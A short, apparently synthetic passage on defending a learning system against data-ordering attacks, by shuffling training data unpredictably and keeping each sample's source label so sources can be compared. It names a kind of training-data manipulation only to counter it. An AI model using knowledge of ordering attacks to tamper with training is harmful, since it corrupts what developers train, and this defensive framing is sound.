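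A learner can prevent ordering attacks by shuffling the data in a way that the attacker cannot predict or influence. Keeping each sample's source label also lets the learner compare sources.
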